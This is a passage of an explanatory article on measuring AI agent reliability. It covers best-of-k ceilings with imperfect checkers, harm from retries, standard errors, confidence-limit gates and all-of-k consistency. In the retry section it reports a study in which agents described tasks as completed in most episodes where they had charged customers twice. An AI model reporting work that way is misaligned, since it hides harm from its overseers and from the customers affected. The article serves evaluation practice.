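The ceiling is lower on hard tasks. With the original checker and a success probability of 0.05, two out of three accepted answers are wrong, because the agent produces nineteen wrong answers for every right one. When tasks vary in difficulty, answers accepted on later attempts are therefore less likely to be right. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a success probability of 0.55 and half 0.05, so the average is still 0.3. Of the answers the checker accepts on the first attempt, 80% are right. By the fifth attempt, most of the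 easy tasks are finished, and only 45% of newly accepted answers are right. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free.

### Research on the limits of retrying

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in real code. It used HumanEval's original unit tests as the checker and HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests, to determine which accepted programs were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts, because the easy problems were solved early. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one,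 the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that analysis. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero.

Those models are old, and a small group of problems with poor tests caused much of the effect. The increase with more attempts was steep for one Llama model and gradual for others. The exact numbers are therefore weak evidence about a current agent, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same tendency in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that a checker had accepted and found more errors on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models given the same task underestimated the errors.

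The checker still needs testing when the model is stronger. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong answers that were accepted. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are probably closer to correct and harder to catch. If it solves 90% of problems and the checker accepts 31% of its errors, about 97% of accepted answers are still right. An owner who upgrades the model but keeps the old estimate of f will expect fewer wrong answers than users get.

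Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges of answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judgment with a majority vote of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, which left the quality of the delivered answers almost unchanged. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change improved final success by 1.2 to 4.8 points. Using a second model for some attempts has a similar weakness, because models tend to fail on the same problems. For one pair of models on MATH, a calculation that assumed independent failures predicted a gain of 5 points, but the actual gain was 1.6.

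A stricter checker can also reject too many correct answers. In one of Iyengar's tests, a language model judged a coding agent's repairs to real software. When the agent had a single attempt, using the judge cut the share of problems it solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct repairs and the agent could not try again. Stricter settings became worthwhile when there were more attempts to choose from. Iyengar advises choosing the number of attempts and the strictness of the checker from a small pilot, in which the tester knows the right answers and records what the checker accepts. The best choice differed so much between benchmarks that every fixed rule Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points on at least one of them.

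### Attempts that change the world

So far we have assumed that a failed attempt only wastes computing time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of doing damage, such as deleting a record or emailing the wrong person, then the chance that at least one of five attempts does damage is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. Stopping at the first accepted answer lowers this risk. The agent in the worked example does this and makes 2.5 attempts on average, so its risk is about 2.5% per task. The risk is still 4.9% on tasks that use all five attempts, which are mostly the hard ones.

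Retrying can also cause damage. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer, and the connection times out before a reply arrives. The charge may already have gone through. If it has, a retry duplicates it. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) reduced duplicates with software that checks whether an action has taken effect before allowing the agent to repeat it.

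Checking whether an action went through before repeating it does not always prevent duplicates. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in a simulated set of services for payments, email, social posts and similar work, and introduced faults. When the only problem was a lost reply and the agent could look up what had happened, the strongest models repeated an action in 0.5% of cases. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56%. The agent then sees a timeout and no charge in the records, exactly as it would if the request had been lost. If it always resends to get the work done, it will charge some customers twice. Li proves that checking the records, however often, cannot prevent this unless the agent knows how long a request may take to arrive.

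The remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request so that the service carries it out at most once, even if the agent sends it again. When Li made every service accept these keys, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. An owner can check whether a service accepts them before allowing retries. The agent's report is a poor safeguard, since the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

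Keys prevent duplicates but not other kinds of harm, such as a first attempt that charges the wrong customer. A more general solution is for the agent to prepare drafts or work on a copy of the data, with only the accepted attempt taking effect. This works well for software repairs but not for phone calls to customers, so nobody could deliver the success rate that best-of-k reports for such calls. Even harmless retries can be unwelcome on long tasks because, as Milletarì and Kundu note, each one takes a lot of time and computing.

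### Where best-of-k is the right figure

When both conditions hold, best-of-k is close to the success rate the user gets. The clearest case is mathematics with a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as an exception to their limit because they do not accept false proofs. Suppose the checker in the worked example accepted no wrong answers but still rejected 5% of right ones. Five attempts would give the user a right answer 81.3% of the time, compared with a best-of-5 of 83.2%, and would never give a wrong one. With such a checker, a failure rate of 99% per attempt would only add expense, provided that the formal statement is the one the user wanted to prove.

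Thorough test suites can come close to this standard, but the number of tests is a poor measure of thoroughness. HumanEval's original tests looked adequate until researchers added more and found that some wrong programs had passed. On CodeContests, a benchmark of competition programming problems, Iyengar found that wrong programs rarely passed even the public tests. An owner can check a suite by writing extra tests for a sample of accepted outputs and counting how many of those outputs fail.

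Best-of-k is also the right statistic for dangerous-capability tests, which estimate what an agent could do at its best. Someone trying to break into a computer system can often discard failed attempts, and can tell which attempt worked by whether they got in. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a 1% success rate may look like a weak capability even when an attacker can afford hundreds of attempts. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $2 an attempt, a 1% success rate means $200 per success. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise warns that testers who set the budget too low may underestimate what a model can do. CAISI, its American counterpart, switched off the safeguards of closed US models when comparing them with the Chinese model Kimi K3, to measure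 their maximum capabilities.

Overestimating an agent's ability leads to too much protection in a danger test but too little in a decision about autonomy, so the cautious choice of statistic differs between the two. A developer may therefore have good reason to publish a high best-of-k figure in a safety report and a much lower average in advice to customers.

The number of attempts counted in tests for dangerous capabilities varies by subject. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records best-of-12 results for hacking challenges, best-of-5 for long written questions on virology, and often a single attempt for tests of AI self-improvement. The case for best-of-k seems weaker in virology than in hacking. A novice with five sets of laboratory instructions may be unable to tell which is right, so the best of the five can overstate how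 much the model helps. An expert who could recognize the right one would benefit more.

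## Measuring average success and its run-to-run variation

Most unsupervised agents get one attempt at each task, and nobody picks the best of several, so the relevant statistic is average success. A tester estimates it by calculating the share of successful runs on each task and averaging those shares across tasks. The estimate is unbiased even with one run per task, but any single estimate may be off by several percentage points.

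Giving every task equal weight suits an owner only if the tasks come up about equally often. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. The equally weighted average is 50%, but if the harder task makes up three-quarters of the work, the agent's success rate in use is 35%.

The tester must also decide which runs count. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 software tasks, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. It discarded and repeated runs that hit a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5. This may be fair when comparing models, but an owner whose agent runs out of steps has no finished work. Counting those 27 runs as zeros would have lowered Opus 5.5's average from 67.3% to about 64%.

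### Why one run per task is weak evidence

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason et al.) measured how much a single-run score can vary. It tested twelve configurations, combining three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. Each configuration made ten attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues graded by automated tests, for a total of 60,000 runs.

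Each pass through the 500 tasks produces a single-run score, the kind most papers publish. Over ten passes, each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness scored from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a developer could have reported a five-point improvement without changing anything.

The median standard deviation across passes was 1.5 points on 500 tasks. This kind of variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so it would be about 4.7 points on 50 similar tasks. A company's own test set may well be that small.

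When the temperature was set to zero, the standard deviation rose in four of the six pairings of model and harness and fell in none. Runs still diverged early, usually within the first few percent of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the first difference typically came at the 5th token at normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to the web framework Django. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, but then one searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

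These open-weight models are far from the strongest available in late 2026, but newer models also vary from run to run. For the seven models that Vrdoljak and colleagues ran five times per task, the 95% margin from this variation was between 0.4 and 1.9 points for the average of the five passes. Opus 5.5 had the largest margin, which corresponds to about 4.2 points for a single pass. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make a series of changes to web applications, repeated its whole evaluation three times for several closed models. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5, about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.043 for GPT 5.6 Luna, whose average grade was only 0.277.

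An agent's total score can also stay the same while many individual tasks change outcome. In *ComponentBench* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two passes through 278 tasks, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. About 24 tasks went from pass to fail, and as many went from fail to pass. The changes may be concentrated in part of the test set. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one model five times on 32 coding scenarios, of which 15 always passed, one always failed and 16 gave mixed results. An owner can therefore use repeated runs to find which tasks to investigate, as well as to measure how much the score varies.

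### Where the variation comes from

Random token selection and rounding on a busy server cause some of the variation. The agent's environment adds more, because a tool may respond slowly or return something different the next time. The model itself may also change. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their agent versions and model names but, like any customer who rents a hosted model, could not fix the build, load or routing behind it.

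When a second language model plays the customer, its wording varies from run to run, and a model that grades the results may give the same run different grades. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated complete runs three times with a fresh agent and a fresh simulated user, and GPT-5.4's success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. When a model graded one fixed set of GPT-5.4's runs three times, the standard deviation was 0.95 points. The two measurements used different settings of GPT-5.4, so subtracting one from the other isn't valid, but they suggest that some of an agent's apparent inconsistency may come from its grader.

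An owner should treat these sources of variation differently. Tools, customers and hosted models will also vary in real use, so a test should include that variation. Inconsistent grading is only measurement error, which a tester can reduce by grading each run several times or by using a program to grade. Repeated grading does not help when the grader makes the same error every time.

Changing the harness can matter far more than any of this. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one harness and 34.9% in the other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably nine agent benchmarks ranked what they tested, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete agents, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. The benchmark scores themselves were less reliable than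 the rankings, which matters because a decision about autonomy compares a score with a threshold. The safest course is to test the exact pairing of model and harness that will do the work.

### Calculating the standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. Milletarì and Kundu derive its square, the variance of the average, as

(between-task variance + average within-task variance of the estimated pass rate) / number of tasks.

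The between-task variance measures how much the agent's success probability differs from task to task. The within-task variance comes from estimating each task's probability from a limited number of runs. For a task with success probability p and N runs, it is p(1 − p)/N, so more runs shrink only the within-task variance.

If an agent has an average success rate of 80%, the total variance of a single run's result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose half of this variance comes from differences between tasks and half from run-to-run variation.

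| Tasks | Runs per task | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | √((0.08 + 0.08)/100) | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | √((0.08 + 0.016)/100) | 3.1 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | √(0.08/100) | 2.8 points |
| 500 | 1 | √((0.08 + 0.08)/500) | 1.8 points |

Going from one run per task to five removes 0.9 points of error, and any number of further runs would remove at most another 0.3. Running 500 different tasks once each gives a much better estimate than running 100 tasks five times each, though both take 500 runs.

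A common mistake is to treat 500 runs on 100 tasks as 500 separate tasks, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points instead of 3.1. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, this mistake gave 2.5 points when the correct figure was 7.3.

The equal split is only an assumption, but running each task twice is enough to estimate the actual split. Half the share of tasks whose outcome changes between the two runs estimates the within-task variance of a single run. For GPT-5 mini in *ComponentBench*, that share was 0.173, which gives a variance of about 0.087. The total variance at 52.5% success is 0.249, so roughly a third of it came from run-to-run variation and the rest from differences between tasks.

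### These tasks or future work

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities that an average can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the tasks in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar tasks.

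For benchmark accuracy, the between-task variance drops out of the formula because the tasks are fixed. In the example with 100 tasks, the standard error is 2.8 points with one run per task and 1.3 with five, and it approaches zero as runs are added. For generalized accuracy, both terms remain, and the error never falls below 2.8 points however many runs there are. As NIST's *New Report* explains, two models may therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar tasks outside it.

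The difference can be large. In the results of Vrdoljak and colleagues, Opus 5.5's margin was 1.9 points for the fixed benchmark and 4.7 for similar tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1's margins were 0.4 and 3.7. The 0.4 is probably partly luck, since five passes are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Fable 5.1 had the largest variation within tasks of all seven models, and with independent runs that variation should have produced a margin of about 1.5.

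A decision about autonomy nearly always concerns future work, so it needs the wider margin. Even the wider margin assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of that work. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that current models found hard, so 67.3% does not estimate how often Opus 5.5 would succeed on ordinary requests. Work can also change over time. The agents that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested improved a flight-delay model using data from 2005 and 2006, but only a third of the improvement remained on flights from 2007.

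An owner can avoid much of this by drawing test tasks at random from recent work, including easy ones. Better statistics can reduce some of the remaining uncertainty. Keller and colleagues use mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI system. This method gave narrower margins of error for 22 AI systems on three sets of questions, but it rests on more assumptions, and none of the three sets tested agents. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies a related method to a single system, and its estimates from five runs per task closely follow a reference based on 80. No such method can make up for a type of task that the test left out.

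### Using the lower confidence limit

A gate is a rule that grants autonomy only if a test result reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80%, the test has 100 tasks with five runs each, and the variance is split equally as before. If the gate uses the measured average, an agent whose true success rate is exactly 80% passes half the time. One with a true rate of 77% still passes about 18% of the time.

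Using the lower confidence limit reduces this risk. At 95% confidence, the limit is the measured average minus 1.645 standard errors. An agent that measures 80% has a lower limit of 74.9% and does not pass. An agent with a true rate at or below the threshold has at most about a 5% chance of passing. The drawback is that some good agents also fail. An agent must measure about 84.6% to pass, so one with a true rate of 85% would pass only slightly more than half the time.

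The stricter gate is usually worth it because passing a bad agent does more harm than failing a good one. A good agent that fails still needs review, which costs money but is safe, and it can take a larger test later. A bad agent that passes does damage that nobody is watching for. Lijo's finding that underestimating a failure rate is worse than overestimating it also supports the stricter gate.

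The lower limit on success also gives an upper limit on failure, which can be compared with the tolerable rate from the break-even rule. For the agent that measured 80%, the upper limit is 25.1%. With the $5 review that catches 80% of failures, the tolerable rate was 31% for a $20 failure and 1.25% for a $500 one. The agent may therefore work alone on tasks where a failure costs $20, but it is far from reliable enough for tasks where a failure costs $500.

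This calculation can still be too optimistic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%. If the 3.1 points in the example were too small by that much, the lower limit would be between 67 and 72%. The method is also unreliable when success is close to 100%. An agent that never fails in a test has an estimated standard error of zero, even though it may still fail later. Trying many versions until one passes also undoes the protection. If ten versions all sit exactly at the threshold and each takes the test on fresh tasks, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

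### Choosing the numbers of runs and tasks

The number of tasks needed depends on how close the lower limit should be to the measured average. For an agent that averages 80% success, a lower limit within three points of the average requires a standard error of 3/1.645, or 1.82 points. That takes about 290 tasks with five runs each, or 480 tasks with one run each. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

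The best number of runs per task depends on what tasks and runs cost. A standard result from survey sampling gives it as

√((within-task variance of one run / between-task variance) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)).

If writing and checking a new task costs $200, a run costs $5 and the variances are equal, the best number of runs per task is √40, or about six. A budget of $23,000 then pays for 100 tasks with six runs each, for a standard error of 3.1 points. The same money would pay for one run on each of 112 tasks, with an error of 3.8 points, or 20 runs on each of 76 tasks, with an error of 3.3. When tasks are almost free, as when a company has thousands of old requests with known outcomes, it is best to run as many different tasks as possible, once each.

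Even then, running some of the tasks twice is worthwhile, because one run per task cannot show how much of the variance comes from the agent's inconsistency. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement instead of an optional setting, and reports using five per task. Five runs per task is a sensible default for an owner who also wants to know whether the agent is consistent, but for estimating average success alone, the money may be better spent on new tasks.

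Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to avoid extra runs, because this can turn variation between runs into variation between tasks. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it gets a question right if its chance was above one half and wrong otherwise. Its answers no longer vary between runs, but the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra runs cannot reduce it. Lowering the temperature may also change the average score. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero. A test should use the same temperature that the agent will use at work.

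Comparing two agents, such as the current version and its replacement, usually takes more data than checking one against a threshold. With the median run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 tasks, reliably detecting a two-point difference takes about nine passes through the tasks for each agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. These figures apply only to performance on those 500 tasks. Miller estimates that detecting a three-point difference on similar tasks in general, four times out of five, takes roughly 1,000 independent questions, even with no run-to-run variation.

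A tester comparing two agents should give both the same tasks and compare their scores on each one. If the same tasks are hard for both, much of the between-task variance cancels out, but less of it cancels when the agents' strengths differ. In the test by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Opus 5.5 scored 3.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but the two agents' scores on individual tasks were only moderately correlated, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to +9.7 points.

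### Related tasks and related runs

The standard error formula assumes that tasks are independent, but many tests contain groups of related tasks. Miller cites DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several of its questions. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP and nearly doubled it on a school mathematics test that asks the same questions in several languages.

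Agent tests have the same problem when several tasks use the same customer database or software project. In *EvoWeb*, an agent handles ten requests in a row on one application, and the code and conversation history carry over between requests. An early mistake can therefore spoil later requests, so the 32 applications are closer to independent units than the individual requests are.

The usual correction for equal groups of m tasks is to multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where r is the correlation between scores in the same group. If the 100 tasks in the example came in 20 groups of five with a correlation of 0.3, the standard error with five runs would rise from 3.1 points to 4.6. When the correlation is 1, each group counts as a single task.

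An owner should also consider larger groups of tasks, such as business areas. Milletarì and Kundu report Qwen3.8-27B's average for each of the five business areas in Thinkingbox-Bench, from 45.7% in consulting services to 64.0% in retail. A company in one of those areas can use that area's average, which is based on about 100 tasks. For a company in any other area, the benchmark's 507 tasks amount to five observations, one per area, with a standard deviation of about seven points.

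Runs may also be related. If a tester makes all the runs on one afternoon and the provider has a fault, the fault worsens every result and the standard error comes out too small. Files left over from one run can also affect the next. To avoid these problems, testers can reset the environment before each run, spread the runs over several days and alternate between agents when comparing them. In their repeated experiments, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had every machine run every pairing of agent and model, so a slow machine could not bias the comparison.

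### The case for average success as the main gate

Of the four statistics, average success needs the fewest runs to estimate well. A single run on a new task adds useful information, whereas a direct estimate of all-of-5 success needs at least five runs on every task. With 500 runs, an evaluator can therefore cover 500 tasks for the average but only 100 for all-of-5. Average success also involves no choice of k, so a seller has one fewer way to make an agent look good.

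When failures cost about the same, the average also converts into money. An agent whose success rate has a lower limit of 95% should fail no more than about 500 times on 10,000 tasks a month, which at $20 per failure is $10,000 in losses. If costs differ, the owner can record the cost of each run instead of a pass or fail and average that. Milletarì and Kundu note that their variance decomposition also works for scores other than pass and fail. The average cost then has its own standard error, although a few very expensive failures would make it unreliable.

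The main objection to the average is still that it ignores consistency. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one harness but solved only 15.5% of tasks on all five attempts. This objection matters little for a large volume of unrelated, low-stakes tasks.

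## Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

Inconsistency matters more when an agent does the same job repeatedly. Thousands of customers may ask an airline's agent for the same change to a booking, and an agent that gets it right four times in five will mishandle some of them every day. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed all-of-k success, written pass^k, to measure consistency.

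### The origin of pass^k

τ-bench tests customer-service agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. The agent talks with the customer, follows a written policy and uses tools to change records. A program then compares the database with the one outcome that the policy allows, and checks that the agent told the customer everything the task required.

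Yao and colleagues argued that best-of-k suits code generation, but that customer service needs a measure of whether an agent succeeds on all k attempts, because the agent gets only one chance with each customer. For the same reason, they left out methods in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and tries again.

Repeated runs of a τ-bench task use the same request and database, but the conversation differs. The simulated customer ran at temperature 1 and the agent at temperature 0, so much of the variation probably came from how the customer phrased things. All-of-k on τ-bench is therefore closer to a test of serving k customers who want the same thing than a test of repeating one conversation k times.

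The best agent in 2024, which used GPT-4o, averaged 61.2% on the shop tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its all-of-8 success on the shop tasks was below 25%. Models have improved greatly since then, but the benchmark's successors are harder. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers have their own tools, so the agent must guide the customer's actions as well as take its own. Success fell significantly when agents had to do this instead of working alone. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released τ³-bench, which adds voice conversations and searches through large collections of company documents. Sierra reported that average success on its banking tasks could still rise by about 63 points, which means the best agent averages roughly 37% and its all-of-k success cannot be higher than that for any k.

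### Estimating all-of-k from a set of runs

Suppose an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task. The estimate of all-of-k success is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

which is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. The tester computes it for each task and averages the results. It mirrors the best-of-k estimator, which counts the groups that contain only failures, and it is also unbiased.

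The estimate can look strange for a single task. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 8, there are 45 possible groups of eight, and only one of them avoids both failures. The estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. But if the agent's success probability is 0.8, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. To see how both figures can be correct, consider every result that ten runs could give when the success probability is exactly 0.8:

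| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Estimate of all-of-8 | Observed rate to the power 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average over many tests | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The estimator is right on average, but only because a few very high results balance many near zero. Raising the observed rate to the eighth power happens to give the right answer after eight successes, but it averages 28.7% over many tests, which is far too high.

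*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example and interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. Ten runs on one task cannot support that conclusion. The same problem affects one of the paper's own results. A customer-support agent was run 16 times with each of four simulated personalities. On a task about refund eligibility, its average success rate was 88 to 94%, while its all-of-8 success ranged from 23% to 50%. With 16 runs, those figures correspond to 14 and 15 successes, so a single extra failure accounts for the whole range.

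Keeping k well below the number of runs, by adding runs or lowering k, reduces this noise. For a task with a success probability of 0.8, the true all-of-8 rate is 16.8%, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 30 points with ten runs and 11 points with 40. With ten runs, the all-of-3 estimate has a standard deviation of 25 points, which is much smaller relative to its true value of 51.2%.

Averaging over many tasks also makes the estimate more precise, which is why benchmarks can set k equal to the number of runs. Each task then counts as 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the overall figure A is at most √(A(1 − A)/number of tasks), so a result of 50% has a standard error of up to 5 points on 100 tasks and 2.2 points on 500. But the result for any one task is still weak evidence, because an agent that succeeds in all five runs may have a success probability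 as low as 55% on that task, at 95% confidence.

### Why it is not the average raised to a power

Two agents with the same 80% average success rate can differ in all-of-5 success, the share of tasks an agent completes on all five attempts. An agent with a 0.8 chance of success on every task scores 0.8^5, or 33%. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 80%. Raising the average to the fifth power would underestimate the second agent's all-of-5 success by 47 points.

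The error is always in the same direction. Let p be the success probability on a task, E[p] its average over all tasks and E[p^k] the all-of-k success. Then

E[p^k] ≥ (E[p])^k.

To prove this, write a for E[p]. For k of 2 or more, the graph of p^k curves upwards between 0 and 1, so it never falls below the straight line that touches it at p = a. In symbols,

p^k ≥ a^k + k × a^(k−1) × (p − a).

Averaging both sides over the tasks removes the last term, because the average of p − a is zero, and leaves E[p^k] ≥ a^k. The two sides are equal only when the agent has the same success probability on every task. For k = 2, the difference between them equals the between-task variance from the standard error formula.

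All-of-k success also cannot exceed the average, because p is at most 1 and so p^k is never larger than p. The two are equal only when, on each task, the agent either always succeeds or always fails. The two invented agents are therefore the extreme cases, and any agent with an average of 80% has an all-of-5 success rate between 33% and 80%.

Real agents can come close to the upper end of the range. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one harness and had an all-of-5 success of 49.1%. If runs were independent and tasks equally difficult, all-of-5 success would be 0.635^5, or about 10%. Its best-of-5 success was 76.2%, so in a typical set of five runs it would solve about 49% of the tasks every time, fail about 24% every time and have mixed results on the remaining 27%. For DeepSWE-preview, the mixed share was 37%.

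The calculation also assumes that runs are independent and that the success probability is constant across runs, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states for both pass@k and pass^k. A provider outage or an unannounced model update breaks these assumptions. If failures cluster, long stretches without any failure and stretches in which almost every run fails are both more common than the estimate implies.

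### What current agents score

Three runs per task have become common in published tests. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 tasks from 18 open-source projects. The agents had to answer questions about the code, write tests, or reorganise code without changing what it does. Programs checked how the tests and reorganised code behaved, and a language model checked all three kinds of work against experts' lists of requirements. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran their desktop agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

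| Test | Agent | Average | All-of-3 | Average cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Atlas | GPT-5.4 in Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% | 8.2% |
| SWE Atlas | Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% | 7.4% |
| SWE Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% | 3.2% |
| OSWorld | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| OSWorld | GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| OSWorld | Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

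The choice of statistic changes some comparisons. On SWE Atlas, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 6.4 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but led by only half a point on all-of-3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs. Moving GPT-5.4 from Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to a minimal one lowered its average from 43.5% to 38.0% but its all-of-3 success only from 29.2% to 28.9%. Codex seems mostly to have added successes that did not repeat, but this evidence is only suggestive because the all-of-3 figures have margins of error of about five points. SWE Atlas also understates the margins for the averages, because it treats the three runs of each task as three separate tasks.

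More runs widen the gap. For the GPT-5 agent on OSWorld, best-of-10 success was about 78% and all-of-10 about 36%.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models on office workflows and professional consultations. A run passed if its combined score for completeness, recovery from errors and safety was above 0.75, and any forbidden action reduced the score to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 passed at least one of three runs on almost the same share of tasks (82.9% and 82.4%), but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all three on 57.8% of tasks and Opus 4.6 on 70.4%. On the workflows alone, the later Claude Opus 4.8 passed all three runs on 75.2% of tasks, compared with 70.8% for Opus 4.6.

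The same study made the agents' tools unreliable. In the harshest setting, each call to a service had a 60% chance of returning an error or a delay. Best-of-3 success hardly changed, while all-of-3 success fell by up to 24 points. Even Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three models in the main comparison, fell from 70.8% to 56.5%. Tests with perfectly working tools will therefore tend to overstate how consistently an agent succeeds in real use. Much smaller disturbances can matter too. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop, Sonnet 4.6's all-of-3 success dropped from 61.2% to 55.7%.

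The newest models still fail to repeat some of their successes. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, on 97 tasks in industrial quality control. Depending on the model, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 23% to 37% of the tasks, and all three times on 10% to 29%. These tasks are unusual because many of them require the agent to stop or change course when a check on the data fails. On the 18 tasks that called for a different analysis, 11 of the 13 models never succeeded all three times on any task, and no model did so on more than two.

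### Whether all-of-k should be the gate

All-of-k is good for identifying agents that succeed partly by luck. On Claw-Eval, best-of-3 alone would give an owner little reason to prefer Opus 4.6 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average shows only part of the difference between the two agents because it doesn't measure consistency.

A weakness of all-of-k is that k is often chosen arbitrarily and can decide the result. Suppose one agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on each run of every task, and another always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest. The second agent scores 80% at every k. The first scores 90% at k = 1 and 81% at k = 2, but falls behind at k = 3 with 73%. If the threshold for passing is 50%, the first agent passes at k = 6 and fails at k = 7, though its reliability is the same. Most published tests use three or five runs because more would cost too much, regardless of how the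 agent will be used.

Users also rarely repeat the same task. For a batch of k different tasks, the average success rate raised to the power k is a better estimate of the chance that the agent completes them all. By the inequality, all-of-k is never lower than this estimate, and it can be far higher. An owner who used Devstral-2's all-of-5 success rate to predict results on batches of five different issues would expect nearly five times as many flawless batches as the agent delivers.

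All-of-k is more relevant when many users ask for the same thing, as in τ-bench. Even then, a fair test should include the variation that occurs in practice, such as different wordings of the same request. Rabanser and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each task and found that many models remained sensitive to the wording of an instruction, though most coped well with tool faults. A test that repeats a single wording would miss the failures that other wordings cause.

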